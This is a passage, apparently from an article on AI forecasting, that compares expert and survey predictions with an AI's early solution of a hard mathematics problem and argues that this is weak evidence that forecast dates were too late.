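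Even so, very few people expected a solution by 2026. Todd, who took part in the panel, had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. One reason was that people had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. One week before the announcement, forecasters still put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at 2035, according to Yudkowsky. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted this kind of progress. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

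Researchers in the 2023 survey also gave an early solution some chance. If the curve for this task had the same shape as the one for HLMI, it reached 10% in 2028, about four and a half years after the survey, so researchers as a group gave AI a chance of somewhat under 10% of solving such a problem by November 2026. If all 39 forecasts were well calibrated, we would expect AI to do about four of the tasks before their curves reached 10%, so one early success is weak evidence that the dates as a whole were too late.
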